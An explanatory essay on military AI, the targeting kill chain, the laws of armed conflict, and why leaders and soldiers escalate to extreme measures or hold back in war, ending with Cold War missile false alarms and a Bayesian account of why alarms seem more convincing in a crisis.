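# The pressures of war on people and AI systems, and the use of intelligent computers in war and civil conflict

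## What military AI does and what limits the use of force

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work in war which once needed human perception or judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in drone footage, ranking targets or steering a missile. Armed forces use it under short deadlines, with incomplete information, and often after losses to which they feel they must respond. These pressures can push leaders, soldiers and institutions toward an *extreme measure*, a use of force or coercion that they would have rejected before the conflict began. The pressures also affect AI systems, partly because hurried people give them more of the work, and partly because their output can change when a situation involves a threat or a deadline. Law, military procedure and the choices of individual commanders limit the use of force, some more firmly than others.

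### Three uses of computers in war

The oldest use of military AI is warning and defence. Radars and satellites send data to a computer, which separates aircraft and missiles from birds and noise, works out where they are heading and helps a crew decide whether to fire. Some of these systems can fire by themselves, because a missile flying low toward a ship may leave the crew only seconds to react.

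A second use of AI is to advise people. A *decision-support system* is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which a person then approves or rejects. Such systems are older than modern AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always returns the same answer for the same figures. Newer systems learn patterns from large sets of data, and people often find it hard to trace how an input led to an output. Some decision-support systems only describe the situation, for instance by plotting enemy positions on a map. Others predict what an enemy will do or recommend a course of action. An officer given a ranked list of targets has less left to decide than one given a map. Some recent systems include a *language model*, an AI system that is trained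 on text, answers questions and can act as an adviser or agent.

*Autonomous weapons*, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, uses much the same definition. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts even landmines as autonomous weapons, because the victim sets them off, so an autonomous weapon need not have any software. A drone that only flies itself to a destination does not qualify, and neither does a missile that locks on to a target someone has already chosen. More complex autonomous weapons compare sensor readings with a "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of tank, and strike whatever matches. The person who activates the weapon therefore cannot know exactly what it will hit, or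 when. According to the ICRC, armed forces mostly use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an operator who can call off the attack. The ICRC also reports growing investment in swarms and in loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area until they find a target to dive into.

The categories overlap. An air-defence system is an adviser while its crew decides on each shot, and becomes an autonomous weapon when the crew switches it to automatic. Militaries also use AI outside these three categories, in logistics and cyber operations. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists cyber operations among the applications that pose significant risks.

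### From SAGE to the wars of 2026

In the 1950s the US Air Force built SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a network of computers that combined reports from many radars into one picture and guided fighter aircraft toward approaching bombers. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme to produce a driverless vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a system for managing naval battles. The programme fell well short of its goal of machine intelligence. In April 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven to apply machine learning to drone video. Nadibaidze and colleagues write that Maven was supporting operations against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria by the end of that year. Reports of AI in targeting came from Ukraine after 2022 and from Gaza after October 2023. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran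 on 28 February 2026, US forces used Maven as they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

### The kill chain

At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, a report placed Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's ruler, in a Baghdad neighbourhood. According to Benitez (2017) in *It's About Time*, a B-1 bomber changed course for the target at 2:48 and had left a large crater by 3 p.m. Hussein survived, but US troops captured him that December. The *kill chain*, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result, took about an hour in this case.

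The US Department of Defense's joint doctrine (2018) divides the targeting chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

To *find* a target, sensors must pick up something that might be one. Maven began with this step. US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of video by 2019, and before Maven, people searched such footage by eye.

In the *fix* step, analysts confirm what the object is and exactly where it is, and estimate how long it will stay within reach. Software can combine the video with satellite images, intercepted communications and location data.

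Sensors then *track* the truck until the strike has had its effect. If they lose it, the analysts will probably have to fix its position again, and may have to find it again first. Image-recognition software can help track a moving object.

The decision is made in the step called *target* in the doctrine. Staff check whether striking the truck would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. They estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and send a recommendation to whoever has authority to approve it. According to the doctrine, all this can take a long time. Decision-support systems can rank the targets, match them with weapons and estimate the damage.

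In the *engage* step, a commander sends the order to a crew, which has to receive and understand it. Checks on the target's identity continue until the strike is over. An autonomous weapon changes this step most, because it finds and selects targets itself after the last human decision.

Finally, staff *assess* the damage and decide whether to strike again. Here software can compare images from before and after.

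Under the US doctrine, several of these steps can proceed at once, and an aircraft with both sensors and weapons may complete the first five alone, with a much shorter approval process. Software can also affect who dies without being connected to a weapon. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting, and most of that work comes before anyone decides to fire.

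Militaries describe a person who must approve each strike as "in the loop", and one who supervises and can intervene as "on the loop". A person in either role can still judge badly. If software flags ten trucks as rocket launchers and is right about seven, an officer who approves all ten without looking shows *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. If officers judging by eye would get only five in ten right, one who ignores the software shows *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than human judgement. Warning officers to trust the machine less may reduce automation bias but worsen algorithm aversion. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises commanders to watch for automation bias especially in stressful situations.

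### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The *law of armed conflict*, also called international humanitarian law, is the body of rules on conduct in war. It binds both sides, whoever started the fighting. The main treaty on attacks is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually known as Additional Protocol I. The United States, Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan have not ratified it, but its core rules still bind them as customary law, which binds states because states have generally come to treat it as binding.

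*Distinction* means that forces may aim attacks only at combatants and military objectives. They may fire at a truck carrying a rocket launcher, but not at the same model of truck carrying a family. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A civilian lorry that takes soldiers to the front in the morning may therefore no longer be a lawful target by the afternoon. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must presume that they are. Soldiers who surrender, or whose wounds leave them defenceless, are also protected, and the ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons can respect this protection. In sensor data, a soldier who is putting a rifle down may look much like one who is about to shoulder it.

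*Proportionality* applies when the truck stands beside an occupied block of flats. The launcher is still a lawful target, but the attacker must hold fire if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Killing forty residents to destroy one broken launcher would violate the rule on almost any reading, but a launcher about to fire on a barracks is a much harder case. The treaty sets no number or ratio for deciding what is excessive. The test depends on what the commander could expect beforehand, so the outcome alone does not prove or rule out a violation.

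*Precaution* is the duty to take practical steps to spare civilians. If the truck is likely to leave town within twenty minutes, and a strike on the empty road beyond would achieve the same thing, the commander should wait. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must call off the attack if it turns out that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it.

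All of these are judgements about a particular place and moment, and the ICRC holds that people have to make them. A person using a decision-support system can make them when the recommendation arrives, but with an autonomous weapon the last chance is before activation. The ICRC concludes that the user must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and time in which it is active. This demanding standard rests partly on the ICRC's view that an "attack" begins when someone activates the weapon, on which opinions differ.

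### How a civil conflict differs

A *civil conflict* is organised violence within one state, from civil war to armed repression and coups. Civil wars far outnumber wars between states. *UCDP* (2026), Uppsala University's summary of its yearly data on organised violence, lists 65 conflicts in 2025 with a state on at least one side. States fought each other in only eight of them, though that was the highest number since the series began in 1946. But one of these, the war between Russia and Ukraine, accounted for about 62 percent of the world's battle deaths that year. Massacres of civilians, which the university counts separately, killed around 76,500 people in 2025, more than five times as many as the year before, mainly because of the killings in the Sudanese city of El Fasher.

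In a war between states, members of the armed forces have the right to fight. Additional Protocol I makes them prisoners of war on capture, and the captor cannot try them merely for having fought. A rebel in a civil war has no such right, and the government may prosecute him for treason or murder over an act that would be lawful for a soldier in a war between states. Rebels also tend to live among civilians and fight without uniforms. An army that cannot recognise them by sight may turn to software that infers from a person's contacts whether someone is a rebel, which is far less certain than recognising a tank.

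The basic rules on attacks also apply in civil wars. The ICRC's online casebook treats the customary rules on the conduct of hostilities as applicable in both kinds of war, though the *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* marks some as only "arguably" applicable in civil wars, where state practice was less extensive. Riots, protests and many coups do not reach the level of armed conflict, so human rights law and domestic law govern the use of force and allow the state to kill only as a last resort to protect life. A drone strike that would be lawful against a rebel column would be an unlawful killing if the government aimed it at the leaders of a demonstration.

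### What the law permits and what it requires

Much of the law of armed conflict permits force within limits but does not require it. An army may kill enemy soldiers while they sleep in their barracks, and it may carry out an attack that it knows will kill some civilians, provided the toll is not excessive. A commander may destroy a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross, or leave it standing because the town will need it after the war. The law does require armies to verify targets, take precautions, spare those who surrender, and stop an attack when the facts no longer justify it.

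*Restraint* means using less force than one could, or than the law permits. Governments often order it through rules of engagement that are stricter than the law, but they can also loosen these rules. Under US Department of Defense doctrine, the acceptable risk depends on the kind of war. In a major campaign, a commander may accept more danger to civilians in order to hit an enemy's weapons of mass destruction quickly, while in a limited operation the danger to civilians may call for slower and more detailed coordination.

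*Escalation* is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Heavier bombing on the same front raises the intensity, and an attack on a third country widens the scope. An *extreme measure* is one that goes beyond the actor's own earlier standard. An escalation that a government planned before the war therefore need not be extreme, and an extreme measure can be legal. For example, a cabinet that comes to accept civilian losses it once thought intolerable has taken an extreme measure even if every strike passes the proportionality test. Evidence of people's earlier standards has to come from what they said, wrote or did before the fighting. With a language model, researchers can make the comparison directly by giving the same model a calm version of a crisis and then one with a threat or a deadline.

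## How war pushes leaders and soldiers toward extreme measures

In June 1938 British prime minister Neville Chamberlain told the House of Commons that deliberate air attacks on civilians were against international law. By February 1942 the British government was ordering its bombers to aim at the built-up areas of German cities. The pressure to abandon such limits can come from the enemy, from a leader's position at home, and from the way people think when they feel threatened. More than one of these can operate in the same war.

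### Matching the enemy

The oldest of these explanations comes from the Prussian general Clausewitz, in *On War*, most of which he wrote in the 1820s. He first considers war in the abstract, as a fight between two wrestlers, and argues that each side drives the other to extremes in three ways. If one side uses force without regard to bloodshed and the other holds back, the first gains an advantage, so the second has to stop holding back. Each must also aim to disarm the other completely, because an enemy who is not yet beaten may still win and dictate terms. Finally, each side matches its effort to the enemy's strength, which Clausewitz defines as means multiplied by will, so when one side adds troops to get ahead, the other does the same.

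The use of gas in the First World War followed this pattern. Germany released chlorine near Ypres in April 1915. The British denounced the attack, and five months later they released chlorine themselves at Loos.

Clausewitz thought that real wars usually stop short of the extreme, though people often cite him as if he thought the opposite. Enemies know each other's history, so each can judge the other by what it has done and need not assume the worst. A war also consists of many blows, since no country can bring its whole population, its fortresses and its allies into action on one day, and both sides hold something back for later. The loser often regards defeat as a passing evil that politics may repair. Above all, wars have a political purpose, and a government that wants one province will sacrifice less for it than it would to survive. The two sides can also match each other in doing less,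 because when one holds back out of weakness, the other has a good reason to limit its own effort.

Clausewitz argues that a war comes closest to the extreme when the stakes are highest and the two peoples already hate each other. Even a minor quarrel can then set off an explosion of violence. Pauses help keep a war from the extreme because they give commanders time to repair mistakes, while unbroken fighting inflames feelings and makes every act more dangerous. As he points out, this is a philosophical argument, and it gives no way to measure how strong this pressure was in any particular war.

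### Striking first out of fear

A government may also attack an enemy from whom it wants nothing, because it fears being attacked first. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same.

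Whether fear of an attack justifies a first strike depends on how likely the attack is and how much striking first would reduce a country's losses. Let *a* be the country's losses in a war in which it strikes first, *b* its losses in a war in which the enemy does, and *p* the probability that the enemy will strike. Count peace as no loss. Striking first brings a certain loss of *a*, and waiting brings an average loss of *p* × *b*, so striking first looks better when *p* is greater than *a*/*b*. If *a* is 60 and *b* is 100, a government would have to put the probability of an attack above 0.6 before it made sense to strike. Now suppose the country acquires faster weapons that can destroy most of the enemy's missiles before launch. That might cut *a* to 30, and the threshold would fall to 0.3. Leaders who put the probability of an attack at 0.4 would then have a reason to strike first, even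 though the enemy's intentions had not changed.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute that worked largely for the air force, called this threshold the "critical risk". In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), he used a more general version in which peace has its own value, so a bad peace lowers the threshold. If, after defeats abroad or unrest at home, even peace means a loss of 20, the threshold in the first example falls from 0.6 to (60 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 0.5.

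Ellsberg used the idea to show how a weapon meant to deter an attack could make one more likely. His example was a plan to put slow, unprotected American missiles in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack would destroy most of them, so they would add little to the damage the Soviet Union would suffer if it struck first (*a*), but a good deal to the damage if the United States struck first (*b*). If *b* rose from 100 to 150 while *a* stayed at 60, the Soviet threshold, meaning the probability of an American attack above which striking first is the better choice, would drop from 0.6 to 0.4. The missiles would also make an American first strike more attractive, which would give Soviet leaders more reason to expect one. Missiles on submarines have the opposite effect, because they survive a surprise attack and can be used to retaliate. Once *a* is as large as *b*, striking first gains nothing even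 if the enemy is certain to attack.

In a later RAND study, *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (1988), Kent, DeValk and Thaler reached a similar view. They compared how badly a side would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited, and judged that the American and Soviet forces of the time gave neither side undue temptation to strike first. They also warned that simply cutting the number of weapons might increase the temptation, since the kinds of weapon and where each side based them mattered more than the total.

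Schelling found that between two calculating players, the danger of attack either stays where it began or jumps to certainty. He had set out to show how this sort of fear grows, with each side becoming more afraid because the other is, but in his model it does not. He gave each player a known chance of attacking through irrationality or accident, and chose payoffs that make a player attack if the other's chance of attacking is above 0.5. If each player's chance is 0.2, both wait, and each knows that the other will wait, so neither has reason to grow more afraid. If one player's chance rises to 0.8, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks too.

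Fear compounds when people act from nervousness. Suppose two armed men face each other, and each man's chance of shooting is 10 percent plus half of the other's chance. Both chances rise to 20 percent. If each man instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, both rise to 100 percent. Schelling found that an error-prone warning system can have the same effect on calm people. A government that grows more afraid of surprise will demand less evidence before it launches, and so becomes more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber. The other side sees the greater danger and lowers its own standard of evidence. Both would be safer if neither had lowered its standard. One of Schelling's remedies is for the richer side to pay for improvements to its enemy's warning system.

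The numbers in such models are guesses about what leaders believe, and Ellsberg offered his own to raise useful questions, not to answer them. No country has started a nuclear war. In conventional war, the closest example of striking first for fear of being attacked may be Israel's attack of 5 June 1967, which destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within hours. Striking first is a large advantage when the enemy's aircraft are parked in the open. But historians still disagree about how likely Israel's leaders thought an Egyptian attack was.

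### Fighting on to stay in power

The people who decide whether to continue a war may face quite different consequences from everyone else in their country. The first-strike calculation leaves out this difference because it treats a country as one person.

Suppose a losing government could make peace now at a loss to the country of 20. If it fights on, it has a 10 percent chance of a victory worth 50 and a 90 percent chance of ruin, a loss of 100. For the country, fighting on is worth 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 100, or −85, which is far worse than −20. But if the leader will lose power after any defeat, including a mild one like this peace, the only chance of keeping it is the 10 percent chance of victory. Political scientists call this *gambling for resurrection*. It can make extreme measures attractive, as well as a longer war, because anything that raises the odds of victory from 10 to 12 percent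 helps the leader, however much it harms the country. The temptation disappears if the leader has a fair chance of surviving a mild defeat, and in this example 15 percent would be enough.

Citizens can prolong a war by trying to hold their leader to account. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, start from the fact that a head of government knows much more about a foreign war than the public does. Voters cannot tell whether starting the war was sensible, so they judge the leader by how it turns out. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is losing a reason to continue a war that voters would stop if they knew what the leader knows.

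How strongly leaders are tempted should then depend on what happens to them if they lose. Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, compared democracies, dictatorships and "mixed regimes", which lie between the two. He found that only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to be exiled, imprisoned or killed, as well as removed from office, after moderate and disastrous defeats alike. Wars that mixed regimes were losing also lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides.

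Imperial Germany is a leading case in *War and Punishment*, the book in which Goemans developed the argument. Under American pressure, Germany had agreed in 1916 not to sink merchant ships without warning. In January 1917 its leaders decided to resume such attacks, although they expected this would probably bring the United States into the war. The navy predicted that Britain would have to seek peace within about five months. The United States declared war in April, and Britain did not give in. The decision looks like a gamble for resurrection, but it is hard to be sure, because many of the officers who pressed for it seem to have believed the navy's forecast, and a leader who overrates the odds behaves the same way as one who knows they are poor and has nothing to lose.

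Later research looked at the leader's own responsibility for the war. Croco developed this idea for wars between states in *Peace at What Price?* (2015), and Prorok tested it on a random sample of civil wars from around the world between 1980 and 2010. Government and rebel leaders who were responsible for the war were less likely to end it or make concessions, and their wars were more likely to finish in an extreme outcome. They were also more likely than other leaders to be punished after fighting badly, as the theory requires. So replacing a leader may make it easier to stop a war, even if the successor wants much the same things.

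### How threat narrows thinking

Leaders also make mistakes that serve nobody's interests, including their own. *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) proposes that threats affect individuals, groups and organisations in much the same way, an effect called *threat rigidity*. They consider less information from fewer sources, and control passes to fewer people higher up. As a result, they fall back on the response they know best.

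Threat rigidity does not always make people more violent, because the response they know best might be to wait for orders or to negotiate. In an army at war, though, that response is quite likely to be the use of force in the way the troops have practised. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II hoped that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that it was impossible to improvise the deployment of so many men, and the army went west as planned. His reply resembles threat rigidity, but the railway timetables were a real obstacle, and one such case is not enough to separate the two explanations.

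Staw and colleagues built their theory from earlier research and collected no new data. Much of the evidence on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s, and definitions of "threat" and "control" varied between studies. Later experiments give the theory some direct support. In one, 27 teams of three worked on a complex planning problem, and some believed that the oxygen in the room might be reduced, though it never was. The threatened teams took in less information and discussed less, their leaders were more controlling, and the members helped one another less. *Learning about stress from building, drilling and flying*, a review of research on teams outside medicine, also found that the reported effects of stress were mostly harmful and included a narrower focus. But applying findings from a frightened planning team to a war cabinet is a large extrapolation.

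The theory also has conditions that people often leave out. Staw and colleagues expected a group to unite when the threat comes from outside and the group thinks it can win. If its members blame their own failings or expect to lose, they are more likely to argue and to turn against their leaders. Staw and colleagues also did not think rigidity was always bad, since a familiar response may be right when the situation has changed only a little. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed four decades of research and complained that many scholars had used the theory without keeping to its assumptions. They thought it was still unclear which kinds of threat produce rigidity. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003), in *Organizing For Resilience*, objected that researchers had treated rigidity as inevitable. There is some reason to think it can be avoided. *Reexamining threat rigidity*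 (2009) recommends crew resource management, which trains airline crews to share information and junior officers to speak up.

The psychologist Irving Janis, in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), used the word *groupthink* for what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives properly. Doubters keep quiet, others take their silence for consent, and the group comes to overrate its morality and its chances of success. Janis's main example was the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that President Kennedy's advisers approved in 1961. He contrasted it with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when mostly the same people argued at length over several options and avoided war.

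Janis chose his examples knowing how they had ended, which makes it easy to find bad reasoning behind the failures and good reasoning behind the successes. Staw and colleagues pointed out that all the failures he studied involved an outside threat, which may have caused the harm he attributed to the group's closeness. They cited an experiment in which making a group more cohesive did not worsen its decisions, contrary to Janis's prediction. Bringing in outsiders should help if closeness is the cause, but if threat is the cause, the outsiders may soon start to think like everyone else in the room.

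Some of the evidence about soldiers in the field is more direct. In 2006 the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team surveyed soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 percent admitted to hitting or kicking a civilian, or damaging civilian property, when it was not necessary. Soldiers who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or showed signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely as others to report such behaviour. The survey cannot show that combat caused the behaviour, and some who had mistreated civilians presumably did not admit it.

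### Supreme emergency and the bombing of German cities

Leaders sometimes take an extreme measure after careful thought because they believe the alternative is worse than breaking the rule against it. The philosopher Michael Walzer examined this justification in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He holds that armies may not deliberately kill civilians, even to win sooner or to save their own soldiers, except in what he calls, using Winston Churchill's phrase, a *supreme emergency*. The danger must be imminent and of an exceptional and horrifying kind, such as the enslavement or extermination of a people, and there must be no other way to prevent it. An ordinary defeat is not enough to justify the exception.

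Walzer tested the idea on *area bombing*, the British policy of bombing whole districts of German cities. Britain began the war in 1939 promising to attack only military targets. By late 1940 France had fallen, Britain had no major ally still fighting in Europe, and bombers were almost its only means of striking at Germany. They flew at night to avoid German fighters, and they were very inaccurate. In August 1941 the civil servant David Bensusan-Butt found from aerial photographs that only about one in three of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. A city was about the smallest target such a force could reliably hit. In February 1942 a directive made the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, the main object of the bombing.

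Walzer accepts that Britain faced a supreme emergency at first, because a Nazi victory looked possible and he thinks it would have been an exceptional catastrophe. But the Soviet Union entered the war in June 1941 and the United States in December, and by some point in 1942 Britain was no longer in danger of defeat. Roughly nine-tenths of the bombs that the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command dropped during the war fell in 1943 or later. Some of them burned much of Hamburg in July 1943 and, together with American bombs, Dresden in February 1945, where about 25,000 people died. By Walzer's test, then, most of the killing was unjustified. He adds that even in a real emergency, leaders who order such acts do wrong and must bear the guilt. After the war Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, did not receive the peerage that other leading commanders did, and Walzer sees this as a belated and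 rather unfair admission that the bombing had been wrong.

In *Terrorism, Morality, and Supreme Emergency* (2004), the philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that the supreme emergency exception favours states. If a government may kill civilians to save its people from destruction, it is hard to see why a stateless people or a rebel movement may not do the same. Coady preferred to give up the exception altogether, since those who claim it will usually be judging their own case. Walzer answered in *Arguing About War* (2004) that terrorism might be defensible too, but only against an oppressor intent on genocide and only with some chance of success. He thought no recent terrorist campaign met these conditions.

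That answers the charge of favouring states, but the people who must decide whether the emergency is real are still the ones under threat, which can narrow their judgement. The British case also suggests that an emergency measure is hard to stop. By 1943 Britain had a very large bomber force, with the factories and crews to sustain it, and the bombing policy no longer depended on the danger that had first excused it.

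### Where restraint held

Leaders and soldiers can resist each of these pressures. Apart from a few disputed incidents, the armies that fought in Europe in the Second World War did not use gas against one another, although both sides had large stocks. Germany had also developed nerve agents, which the Allies lacked.

In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro asked why Britain and Germany refrained from gas warfare in the Second World War, comparing gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. Both countries had hoped to avoid all three, but only the restraint on gas held. International law cannot be the whole explanation, because the rules for submarines were at least as clear as the ban on gas, and a German submarine broke them on the first day of the war with Britain by sinking the liner *Athenia*. Moral revulsion does not explain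 Germany's restraint either, since the Nazi government used gas to murder more than a million people in its camps. Fear of retaliation must have played a part, but it did not prevent the bombing of cities, even though each side could retaliate for that too.

Legro himself argues that armed forces prefer the kinds of war they have trained and organised for. The Royal Air Force had believed in long-range bombing since the 1920s and pressed for permission to do it. Neither the British nor the German army had much use for gas, which slowed an advance and burdened their own troops. Such preferences could prevail even against a determined leader. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military advisers to consider gas attacks on Germany. They advised against it, and he gave way, complaining that he could not overcome the clergy and the soldiers at once. Legro's explanation is attractive, but its evidence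 comes from three kinds of warfare in a single war.

Countries have refrained from using nuclear weapons for even longer. None has used one in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. The usual explanation is fear of retaliation, but Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), pointed out that the United States also held back when it had little retaliation to fear. It was the only country with the bomb until 1949. It later accepted a stalemate in Korea and a defeat in Vietnam against enemies that had no nuclear weapons, although in both wars its leaders had to consider how the Soviet Union might respond. That danger was much smaller in the Gulf War of 1991, and the United States still did not seriously consider using nuclear weapons.

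Tannenwald argues that a *nuclear taboo* developed, a widespread belief that using nuclear weapons is simply wrong. Some of her best evidence comes from officials who disliked the taboo. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that it would somehow have to be destroyed, because it kept them from treating atomic bombs like other weapons. By the time of the Gulf War, officials had largely stopped thinking of nuclear weapons as a practical choice. Leaders also had military reasons for restraint. Korea and Vietnam had few targets that suited a nuclear weapon, and commanders did not want to reveal that it might achieve little. The records often show both kinds of reason in the same discussion, so it is difficult to say how much the taboo alone restrained leaders.

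The nuclear taboo may also be weaker among the public than among officials. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), asked Americans to imagine a war in which a ground invasion of Iran would kill 20,000 American soldiers. A majority approved of dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city instead, even though it would kill 100,000 civilians. Respondents might think differently if they had to give the order, but the result suggests that public opinion might not stop a president who wanted to use the bomb in such a war.

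## Warning and air-defence computers before machine learning

Whether leaders hold back or strike first depends on what they think the enemy is doing. During the Cold War, their information about the enemy came increasingly from radars, satellites and computers, and people often had only minutes to decide whether to believe it. These systems followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. Their crews had to decide when to trust a machine that was usually right, as users of newer systems also do.

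### False alarms at NORAD

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, watches for missile attacks. On 9 November 1979 its screens showed a huge Soviet attack, as did screens at the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a study of declassified records, ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. A later Archive release put the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400. Officers checked with the radars and satellites, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert.

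The attack was a simulation. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion. Test software had somehow fed the simulation into the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how. The alarm was hard to dismiss because it had all the signs of a full-scale attack on command centres, bombers and missiles (Wright, 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*).

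The next serious alarm, on 3 June 1980, was much less convincing. At 2:26 a.m. a display at SAC showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because missiles from submarines could arrive very soon. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and after that the Pentagon's screens showed missiles from submarines. Two US senators investigated, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the displays at different command posts showed different attacks.

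The cause was a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. NORAD's staff had no screen showing what they were sending. To find the fault, they ran the computers in the same configuration again, and on 6 June the false warning recurred. Some bomber crews started their engines again, according to the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

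One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. Robert Gates, later the secretary of defence, wrote that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at three in the morning and told that 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, and then that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski reckoned that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, his assistant rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the incident to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date seems more likely, partly because a chip turning zeros into 2s could have produced the figure 2,200, although not 250.

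Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, since people had recognised the error and bomber crews could always switch their engines off again. But officials of the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two views differ partly because the senators looked mainly at what Americans might do. Soviet officers might have noticed the bombers preparing for take-off and put their own forces on alert. When journalists asked the Pentagon about such a chain reaction, an official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

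The senators also worried that officers might mistake a real attack for a computer fault. If an attack began with a burst of faulty data, officers might still be looking for a broken chip when the missiles landed. They were used to dismissing alarms. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 147 conferences to assess signals that might have been a threat to North America, and none was an attack. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, complained of complacency about false alerts.

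### Stanislav Petrov's decision

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but Soviet leaders needed most of that time for their own decision, so Petrov had only a few minutes to judge the warning, which he reported as a false alarm.

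David Hoffman, a journalist who interviewed Petrov, tells the story in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Petrov thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. The ground radars showed nothing, but this was weak evidence because missiles at that stage would still have been below their horizon. Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

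Most of these details come from Petrov's own memory years later. He kept a false warning from reaching frightened leaders with an officer's endorsement, but it goes too far to say that he alone prevented a nuclear war. He had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had told them the attack was real.

### Why a crisis makes false alarms more convincing

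The meaning of an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm went off. *Bayes' rule*, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability, shows by how much:

P(attack given alarm) = P(alarm given attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

P(alarm) counts both real and false alarms. Suppose a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of days without an attack. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on a quiet day is 1 in 100,000. Ten million such days would include 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them but also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, so an alarm on a quiet day means about a 1 percent chance of attack.

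If a crisis raises the chance of an attack that day to 1 in 100, 10,000 such days would include 100 attacks. The same sensor would detect 99 of them and give only about 10 false alarms, so an alarm would now mean about a 91 percent chance of attack. People are therefore most likely to believe a false alarm in a crisis, when they are also most prepared to act on it.

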